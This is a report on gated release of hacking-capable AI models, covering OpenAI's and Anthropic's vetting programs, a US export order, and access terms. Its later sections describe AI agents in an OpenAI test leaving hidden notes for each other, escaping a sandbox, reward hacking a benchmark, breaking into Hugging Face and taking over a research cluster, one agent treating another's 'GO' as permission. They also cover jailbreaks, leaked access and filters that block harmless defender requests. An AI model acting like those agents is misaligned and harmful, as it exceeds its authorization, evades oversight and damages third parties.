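OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, the same month it released the first model it rated as highly capable at hacking. Anyone could use the model, but vetted users met fewer interruptions. In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to vetted users. By September, both companies had released a leading model to the public with most advanced cyber work blocked, while giving approved users a way to do that work. Vetted access had become part of the case for releasing such models. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI lists an update to Trusted Access for Cyber among its measures against the model's added risks.

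### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two thresholds for cybersecurity.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Makes attacks easier to scale, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations | Secure the model to a High standard, add safeguards against misuse before outside release, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal use |
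| Critical | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

A model qualifies for either level by meeting just one of the two conditions. The main practical difference between the levels is when safeguards are required. OpenAI can develop a High model and add the misuse safeguards before release, but a Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Someone could steal such a model, or it could attack other systems during a test.

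OpenAI rates its own models. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI has to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Reserving the most dangerous abilities for approved users is one way to do that, though the entries for High and Critical don't mention vetting users.

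### How OpenAI delayed and released Astra

OpenAI slowed its work for two separate reasons in the summer of 2026. One was that its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The company then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to secure its training systems. Astra had no part in the break-in.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, including isolated test environments and limits on network access.

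OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that much of that work was still on hold on August 18, along with the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it checked. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and OpenAI made Astra generally available two days later.

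The strongest evidence for the rating came from tests in which experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. After 29 hours, it had broken out of a browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer, but the experts found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a well-defended operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account, in under 12 hours.

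The results are impressive, but one browser and one operating system do not clearly count as "many" critical systems. Irregular tested other targets and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. OpenAI therefore had to use its judgment, and it chose the more cautious rating.

It is less clear that OpenAI followed the instruction to halt development. It stopped some work on Astra but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that the instruction didn't apply in August, because it had not yet confirmed the rating, and that the new safeguards were ready by the time it did. Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes OpenAI has described mostly add requirements, but outsiders will find it hard to hold a company to rules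 that it revises just as one of its models reaches their limits.

A critique of the 2025 framework, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, had already objected that OpenAI seemed to expect ordinary layered safeguards to be enough for High threats and probably for Critical ones. Astra's safeguards against misuse are also layered.

OpenAI also limited what the public could do with Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI said that access through Daybreak Blue would follow, but three months later Daybreak Blue alone still didn't give users access to those abilities.

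### How Anthropic split Mythos from Fable

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, it said it hoped to give all its users a model of that strength once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. On June 2 it wrote that it had not built such safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. On June 9 it released Fable 5 to everyone and described the model's safeguards as robust enough for general use.

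The two statements can be reconciled because Anthropic was describing different safeguards in the first, ones strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. Fable's safeguards are strong but imprecise. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some harmless requests so that it could release the model sooner. In Anthropic's tests, Fable made no progress on offensive cyber tasks with the classifiers on, although nobody was trying to get around them.

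When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all of Fable's users, most of whom presumably don't work in security, so a penetration tester would probably be switched to Opus much more often.

On the same day, Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted, to the members of Project Glasswing. This arrangement let Anthropic sell the model's general abilities to the public while still vetting users of the dangerous ones. Fable has the cyber capabilities too, despite the headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Only the safeguards keep the public from using them, so a way around the safeguards could become a national security matter, as one did within three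 days.

### What the US government did in June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), as the order is titled, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for the models most capable at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

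The order says that this part of it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to bar Anthropic from letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

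The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes. But a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Opens to the public with cyber work blocked | Opens to Glasswing members |
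| June 12 | Anthropic switches it off worldwide | Anthropic switches it off worldwide |
| June 26 | Stays off | Returns for a group of US organizations, with the government's approval |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls, and access returns the next day | Commerce lifts the controls, while Anthropic continues talks with the government about access for other partners |

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all eight completed it. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to those models could check it.

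Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. The company warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

The law firm Mayer Brown also questions the order's legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It explains that Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export, although the department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't one. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote use, which suggests that Commerce may not already have had it. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn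 the order.

To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

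The jailbreak was in the public model, but vetted defenders lost access too. They were the first to get it back, after the government approved a list of them. On June 26 another developer, which Mayer Brown doesn't name, limited a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. Such steps were voluntary under the executive order, but after the Anthropic letter a developer would have had good reason to agree.

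### The argument for gated release

The companies' case for gated release assumes that open release of the strongest models would seriously help attackers, that defenders can make good use of a head start, that vetting separates defenders from attackers well enough, and that filters on a public model can't yet do so. If any of these assumptions is false, a developer should probably release the model more widely or give it to nobody.

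### Whether open release would help attackers much

Attackers may already have the AI capabilities they need. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), its plan for sharing these tools with defenders, acknowledges that even mid-tier models give criminals a real advantage. Anthropic made a similar point in defending Fable, saying that much weaker models could write the same exploit.

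But Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon got out of Fable with its safeguards on. It is little evidence of what a criminal could do without safeguards, when the difference between models can be large. In one OpenAI test, models had to break through software similar to what OpenAI uses internally. Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol against one. All but one of the flaws involved were zero-days.

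The premise therefore holds for a model well ahead of anything attackers can get, but weakens as other models catch up. Anthropic estimated in June that many rivals would match Mythos between December 2026 and June 2027. Once one of them releases such a model without safeguards, restricting Mythos 5 will protect very little.

### Whether defenders can use a head start

The main reason for doubt comes from Anthropic itself, which wrote in June that people were now struggling to verify, report and patch all the flaws that models found, and that finding flaws was no longer the slow part of security work. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is patched, and even then, people who are slow to install the patch remain exposed.

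The same models can help with patching, as they did for many Glasswing members. Executive Order 14409 also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to confirm reported flaws and coordinate patch distribution.

The value of a head start probably depends on the software. A browser maker can send a fix to most users within days, so a few months' lead could let it fix many flaws before attackers find them. A water utility may run equipment whose maker no longer issues updates, in which case the lead helps only if it's long enough to replace the equipment or disconnect it from the internet.

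### How many attackers would pass the vetting

A hypothetical calculation shows what vetting can achieve. Suppose 10,000 people and organizations apply, and 100 of them (1%) are malicious. Suppose also that the screen rejects 95% of malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones.

Five malicious applicants get in (100 × 0.05), along with 9,405 honest ones (9,900 × 0.95), so about one approved user in 1,900 is malicious. The screen also turns away 495 honest applicants, about five for every malicious one it stops.

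| Applicants | Malicious applicants rejected | Malicious applicants approved, on average | Chance that at least one gets in | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 0.1 | 10% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 5 | 99% | 495 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 20 | Over 99.9% | 495 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 150 | Over 99.9% | 14,850 |

The top row is about the size of Project Glasswing after its June expansion, and the bottom row is in the range of Anthropic's estimate of how many defenders will need these tools. Keeping every attacker out is plausible for a small program but almost certainly impossible for a large one. Glasswing's odds were probably better than those in the table, because Anthropic picked well-known organizations, few of which were likely to be fronts.

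The calculation also assumes that everyone applies once. If a malicious applicant has a 5% chance of approval each time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.95^10). Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a reviewer might recognize a repeat applicant, or the applicant might learn from each rejection and send better forgeries.

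Whether five attackers in 10,000 is acceptable depends on how much harm one of them can do. If attackers mostly commit ordinary fraud and extortion, cutting their number from 100 to five should reduce the harm roughly in proportion, but the cut would offer little reassurance if a single approved attacker could shut down a national power grid. Developers can also monitor approved users and close their accounts, which may limit how long an attacker has access.

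This is the weakest of the four premises for the most dangerous abilities, and I would expect it to remain so as programs grow.

### Why filters alone are not enough

Filters have improved a great deal. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable's classifiers for a bounty and found no universal jailbreak. One could argue from these results that vetting is unnecessary.

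But Fable's filters are hard to beat partly because they block so much. Anthropic gave them what it calls a safety margin, which means they also block requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past them is likely to reach only harmless material. Many of the blocked requests come from defenders, and a better classifier can't fully solve this, because a request doesn't show whether the target's owner has agreed to the testing. Today's filters can't stop most attackers without also stopping many defenders, and vetted access lets some of those defenders use the blocked capabilities.

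Relying on filters is also risky because Fable and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a universal jailbreak of Fable could give the public much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted users. The UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one during brief testing before the launch. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find one eventually and is counting on monitoring to catch its use. The public had no access to Mythos Preview in April, so the arrangement since June is more useful to ordinary customers but less secure.

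### How widely to share access

In its April plan, OpenAI rejected limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners", without naming Anthropic. It proposed stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful or permissive models. Because many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities couldn't run the models themselves, OpenAI planned to reach them through security companies and government programs.

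OpenAI gave priority to organizations whose work protects thousands or millions of other people, and Anthropic chose Glasswing's members for a similar reason. The companies differed more in how many participants they included and in who made the first approach. OpenAI let defenders apply and promised objective checks, while Anthropic picked its partners itself.

The calculation above shows a drawback to each approach. Anthropic's was less vulnerable to infiltration but left out nearly everyone who needed help. OpenAI's reached more defenders but was almost certain to admit some attackers. However, the model OpenAI was offering in April was less capable than Mythos Preview, so admitting an attacker by mistake would do less harm.

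By late 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's access policies had grown more similar. Anthropic had opened Mythos to individual applicants, while OpenAI had become more selective as its models improved. Both companies now review organizations one by one for access to their most permissive models.

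## Conditions of use, logging and withdrawal of access

An organization that passes a developer's review must also accept terms of use. Anthropic presents its terms in its application portal, where members can download a copy, but the full text does not seem to be public. The main conditions appear on Anthropic's help pages and in an approval email that one member published in September 2026. OpenAI requires legal attestations and agreement to its Cyber Abuse Policy. Google has published much less about the terms for Fairwind.

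### Staying within the approved work

OpenAI's policy forbids using its models to compromise a computer system. The ban includes dual-use work done with malicious intent, without permission or "in excess of granted authorization". For example, a tester hired to attack a client's website might find a password there that also opens the client's email server. If the contract covers only the website, using the password on the email server would break the policy, even if the model helped. OpenAI makes the user responsible for staying within scope.

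In the September email, Anthropic allowed members to use the looser safeguards only for the work they had described in their applications, and reserved the right to narrow or revoke their access if they did anything else. A member who had described only malware analysis might therefore have lost access for running penetration tests, even though the model no longer blocked them. Anthropic's tiers now define the permitted tasks. Applicants still have to describe their work, but it is unclear whether that description also limits what they may do.

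Terms can also restrict what members do with their findings. Secrecy protects a company that hasn't yet fixed a flaw, but it can leave other users of the same software exposed. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its position and allowed Project Glasswing members to warn others who might have similar vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). On the same day, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks, Quartz (2026) reported. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had adapted the terms as the program matured.

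### Protecting accounts from thieves

Vetting does little good if a thief can log in as someone who passed it. A fake login page can capture a password and a one-time code, and the thief can then enter both on the real site. Phishing-resistant login prevents this by using a passkey or hardware key that works only with the real site.

Software usually identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who copies a key can use it, so Anthropic bans API keys or limits how long they last.

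| Access | Login | API keys | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access until December 14, 2026 | Multi-factor authentication of any kind | Replaced at least every seven days | None listed |
| Anthropic, Defense Access from December 15, 2026 | Phishing-resistant | Banned | None listed |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant | Replaced every seven days, or banned in the Claude Console | Company email accounts, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks |
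| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Phishing-resistant, with single sign-on | Same as Red Team Access | Same as Red Team Access, plus managed devices with malware protection |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue for individuals | Two secure sign-in methods, including a hardware key | No special rule published | None listed |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Single sign-on for everyone | Must belong to an approved project | Internal use only |
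| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Single sign-on for everyone | Must belong to an approved project | API requests only from approved internet addresses, by default |

Anthropic recommends that members replace API keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity to a service the company already trusts and receives a temporary token. A stolen token would soon expire, while a seven-day key gives a thief much more time. The LLMjacking campaign showed that thieves can send a great many requests within minutes.

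Anthropic's help page is inconsistent about keys for the two higher tiers. Its list of duties requires members to replace keys every seven days, but its setup instructions for the Claude Console, the site where developers manage their accounts, require keys to be turned off. Members who use the Console should turn them off, because their workspaces won't become active otherwise.

Anthropic doesn't explain the purpose of each duty, but most are easy to guess. Background checks may catch some employees who would misuse their access, and company devices are less likely than home computers to carry malware. Outbound network controls limit which external servers a machine can contact, so they could stop an intruder from sending data out or an AI agent from attacking a system outside its authorized scope.

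The Console can check a workspace's login and key settings. For background checks and control of devices, Anthropic asks the organization to attest that it meets the requirements, so a dishonest applicant could lie. Members who joined before October keep their old security requirements for the models they already used, so the new rules don't yet cover all relaxed access.

### Hardware keys and single sign-on at OpenAI

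OpenAI tightened its rules for individuals in stages. From June 1, 2026, individuals with access to its most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that is optional for ordinary ChatGPT users. Organizations could instead attest that they used phishing-resistant single sign-on, in which employees sign in through one company-run login. In August, OpenAI announced that every individual member would need a hardware key by September 1, but it later gave existing members until October 1.

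Advanced Account Security turns off passwords, codes sent by email or text message, and ordinary account recovery by email. A thief who takes over a member's email therefore can't use it to reset the ChatGPT login. However, a member who loses all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

Biometric Update explains that OpenAI's identity check links an account to a real person, while the hardware key protects the account at later logins. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argues that the keys will disrupt the criminal trade in compromised accounts. Yubico makes such keys and benefits from the rule, but its argument is sound for compromised accounts, because a criminal can resell a password to many buyers but can't copy a hardware key. The key doesn't stop members from misusing their own accounts.

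Requiring a hardware key also fits poorly with automated work. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that if every API request required one, a person would have to be present and services could fail. If OpenAI checks the key only at login, a thief can steal an open session. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from addresses the customer has registered, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. A stolen API key therefore doesn't work from the thief's own computer, though it may still work from a hacked machine inside the customer's network.

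OpenAI also recommends that customers run security agents in isolated environments, specify which systems the agents may touch and monitor what they do. It encourages customers to use an automatic reviewer that can block risky actions in Codex. These were recommendations in August, so a customer who ignored them wouldn't necessarily have broken the terms.

### Why Anthropic keeps prompts for 30 days

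Members of Anthropic's program accept closer monitoring in return for looser safeguards, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026). To monitor them, Anthropic has to keep their prompts and Claude's answers for a while, which is incompatible with zero data retention, the contract term under which a developer stores neither.

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Each version may look like an ordinary mistake, but the series is suspicious. A single request to map a network could come from a tester, while weeks of such requests about unrelated companies might suggest a spying campaign.

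Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its Mythos and Fable models for at least 30 days by default. The verification program extends retention to everything members do under it, including work on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. At first, the program didn't admit organizations with zero data retention, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form.

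Organizations that Anthropic has already exempted from retention for Fable or Mythos can now use every model in the program without retention, but only for internal work. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the underlying arrangement for Fable as temporary and says Anthropic may change or withdraw it. Classifiers still screen exempt customers' requests as they arrive.

### Human review and confidential work

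By default, Anthropic's employees can't read stored conversations. If an automated system flags one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log that they can't alter. A human reviewer may recognize that an alarming exchange was part of an authorized test, or that a series of harmless-looking exchanges was an attack.

Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic calls these exceptions rare, but they may be more common for penetration testers, whose legitimate work looks much like an attack. Reviewers may therefore see more of these users' conversations, and Anthropic may keep more of them past 30 days. Anthropic has not published how often it flags approved users.

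Confidentiality is a serious problem for a testing firm. If its staff use Claude to test a hospital, their prompts may contain a map of the hospital's network, working passwords and unfixed security flaws. The firm may have promised not to share this information with outsiders. Even if Anthropic protects the data carefully, it would hold a record that could help someone attack the hospital.

Companies in regulated industries raised similar objections. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many work under strict rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Some would also have to notify all their customers and change contracts before letting another company store their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* argues that once a developer keeps the data for safety monitoring,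 governments may be able to see it too.

### Why most Amazon Bedrock customers cannot join

Amazon's Bedrock service keeps stored Claude data inside Amazon's systems and doesn't yet let Anthropic's reviewers examine conversations that automated systems have flagged. The verification program requires human review by default, so most Bedrock customers can't join.

Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they already have an exemption from data retention. These customers have no stored conversations for its staff to review, so Bedrock's missing feature makes no difference.

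Before the October changes, the security company NopSec announced that it had joined the program through Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Claude Platform on AWS is still open to members at every tier. Anthropic handles that service's stored data itself, so Amazon customers without an exemption can use it if they are willing to let the data leave Bedrock.

### Letting customers keep the logs

Anthropic's planned solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September after consulting more than 100 customers. Activity data would stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Anthropic's automated systems would still look for misuse and stolen credentials over time, but they would send warnings to the customer, and Anthropic wouldn't require its own staff to review them.

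For Bedrock customers, this would remove the need for the human review that Bedrock can't support. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but cloud companies charge for storing and moving the data. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in the fall of 2026, but in early December its program page still listed general availability as upcoming.

Sending warnings to the customer should work well when the customer is a bank and a thief has stolen an employee's login, because the bank wants to stop the thief and can check what the employee was doing. It would work badly if the customer were a front company, since the warning would go to the people responsible for the misuse. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organizations, which makes this less likely, but it hasn't explained what it would do if a customer ignored a serious warning.

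OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also accepts that some risks appear only across several interactions. But OpenAI kept offering zero data retention and began testing a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI would then know of a possible problem even if the customer was causing it, though it would presumably have less information to investigate with.

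Daybreak members have to request zero data retention separately for each API organization. Projects that have it generally need Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

### Using the access to serve customers

Anthropic treats an approved company's own security work differently from the services and products that company provides to its customers, because without limits on outside work, one company could pass its access on to thousands of people nobody had checked.

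| Kind of use | Example | Anthropic's rule in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | A bank's security staff look for flaws in the bank's own payment app | Included in every tier |
| Managed service | Consultants use Claude on a client's code and send the client a report they have reviewed | Needs separate approval |
| Constrained product | Customers start a code scan but can't instruct the model or see its raw output | Needs separate approval; available only with Defense Access and data retention |
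| Unconstrained product | A security dashboard includes a chat box connected to Claude | Not yet available |

A company must name a security contact in each application to Anthropic, along with a senior officer who takes responsibility for the application. The October rules also required managed services to make six security commitments. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal from the program.

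These rules make the confidentiality problem worse for testing firms. The exemption from data retention covers only internal use, so even a firm that has one apparently has to let Anthropic store its prompts when it tests clients' systems. The firm may need each client's consent, or may have to keep the most sensitive details out of its prompts.

Internal and external use can be hard to distinguish. The security company Cymulate says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its researchers use Anthropic's models to study attacks and improve its product, but that customers don't interact with the models directly. This looks like internal research, although customers benefit from the results. Cymulate would need separate approval to put Claude inside the product.

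OpenAI's basic rule is stricter because its definition of internal use excludes "externally offered security services". A firm that tests clients' systems should therefore apply to the partner program, even if its own staff do all the work.

### How members lose access

Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Requiring a violation gives members some formal protection, but Anthropic decides whether one has occurred. The company's general commercial terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, also let it suspend customers for several other reasons, including an attack on its services or a law that prohibits it from serving them. The June export order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 seems to fall under the legal prohibition.

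Members can also lose access by accidentally exceeding their seat limit. Suppose a company with Red Team Access fills its 75 seats with 72 testers and three administrators. If it appoints a fourth administrator who isn't already a tester, it could lose the looser safeguards everywhere in the middle of a test. The rule, set out in Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, stops a company from quietly giving access to far more people than Anthropic approved. Blocking only the extra person would also do that, with less disruption.

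A Defense Access workspace that still allows API keys after the December 15 security deadline won't meet the requirements and will become inactive.

### Whether anyone can appeal

Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply, but it doesn't describe an appeal to a different reviewer or say whether a member it removed for misuse can apply again. Its September email offered a form for reporting wrongly blocked requests, which helps members who still have access.

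OpenAI was more restrictive in August 2026. According to its troubleshooting page, verification didn't support "retries or appeals", and support staff couldn't override or explain a result. OpenAI has a general appeal process for deactivated accounts, but losing Daybreak on an account that otherwise works is a different problem.

No developer seems to have publicly identified an approved user whose access it withdrew for misuse. Such cases may be rare, or the companies may handle them privately. The clearest public example of members losing access resulted from a mistake by OpenAI.

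Around August 19, several people wrote in a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, that they had lost access to Daybreak Blue without warning. One had used it for more than a month. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected a limited number of users and that it had emailed them instructions for verifying their identity again. On its help page, OpenAI apologized and said it had removed access after correcting an error in its verification process. The wording suggests that the process may have approved people it should have rejected, but OpenAI didn't say so.

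Some users reported that the new check failed or wouldn't start. One said they had been rejected three times and then locked out of the process. Another said support staff had confirmed that a technical issue at OpenAI caused the loss of access, but that they couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the new result.

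## Misuse, leaked access and AI agents that exceed their authorization

A verified-access program can fail by allowing harm as well as by mistakenly locking out legitimate defenders. An approved user may attack someone, people the developer never checked may gain access, or an AI agent may exceed its authorized scope without being told to. The most serious public incident so far involved agents that OpenAI itself was testing, and no customer took part.

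### Harm by approved users

No developer seems to have published a case of an approved user harming someone with a restricted model, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The main programs are less than a year old, and a company that finds an exploit on its server usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone whose account was used. The model's developer may have the prompts, but it would have to connect them to an attack it may never hear about.

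Cases where honest testers exceed their authorization would be even harder to count. If a tester uses a model to test a server that the contract doesn't cover, the developer's logs may look like those of any other test, and the client and the testing firm may settle the matter privately.

### Unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

The main public report of leaked access concerns Claude Mythos Preview. On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since April 7, the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Bloomberg relied on documents, screenshots, a live demonstration and a person familiar with the matter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

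Fortune (2026) reported that the group got in partly because one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group also used information that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. It still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's systems. It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment, according to The Next Web. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published its findings, so the public doesn't know what the group asked the model to do or when its access ended.

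If the reports are right, neither better vetting of Project Glasswing's members nor the login rules they have to follow would have kept the group out, because it came in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. Two weeks of regular use also suggests that Anthropic's monitoring either missed the group or didn't lead anyone to shut it out. However, the reports describe people using the model where it was hosted, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off.

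### What OpenAI was testing in July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in began during a routine test in which OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well several models could write exploits, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

OpenAI had turned off many of the safeguards its customers encounter to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that it had reduced the models' refusals of cyber requests and run the test without its usual classifiers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also ran without the standard instructions or the automatic reviewer used in its products. The monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble were not running on these tests.

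That left the sandbox, a set of isolated virtual computers with no direct internet connection, as the main barrier. Agents could install software packages only through an internal service. Forrester criticized OpenAI for treating the sandbox as reliable while pushing the models to get past obstacles.

### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in, some of them weeks earlier.

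| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in the package service and used it to reach the internet | One internal team noticed, but the leaders who later handled the July outage didn't grasp what was happening |
| June 27 | Set off an alert by probing the research network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 4 to 7 | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Rebuilt the service, blocked known routes and resumed testing |
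| July 8 and 9 | Found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet | Didn't detect it |
| July 10 to 13 | Used credentials found online and previously unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems | Didn't detect it |
| July 13 to 19 | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Began investigating after an alert on July 19 |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its users' datasets. They also took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. It reported no effect on its customers' data.

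The agents were looking for answers to the test. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task in a way its designers didn't intend. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. But some had read online that the grader also checked whether a solution used the intended flaw, so they kept going. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the break-in didn't improve the agents' scores.

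Many of the agents had enough information to recognize that they were exceeding their authorization. One agent wrote in its reasoning that its instructions didn't cover harm to Hugging Face's real systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated the message as authorization and went ahead, although only Hugging Face could have given that permission. Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

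### What the incident means for verified access

The Next Web reported that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model Daybreak Red customers use, played no part in the breach. But OpenAI built that model from Sol, which did take part. Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Daybreak Blue customers use Sol itself, without the screening that was also missing from the test.

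Customers' agents have protections that the test agents lacked. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. Customers who build their own agents on OpenAI's API may not get the full benefit, because they write the software and instructions themselves.

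The incident also showed why defenders want verified access. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack, leading commercial models refused to examine the attackers' commands, according to Forrester. The staff used open-source models instead. OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, but only after the company had contained the attack. Other organizations that wait for an emergency before applying may also get access too late.

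By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to Euronews.

### Agents that left their scope in other tests

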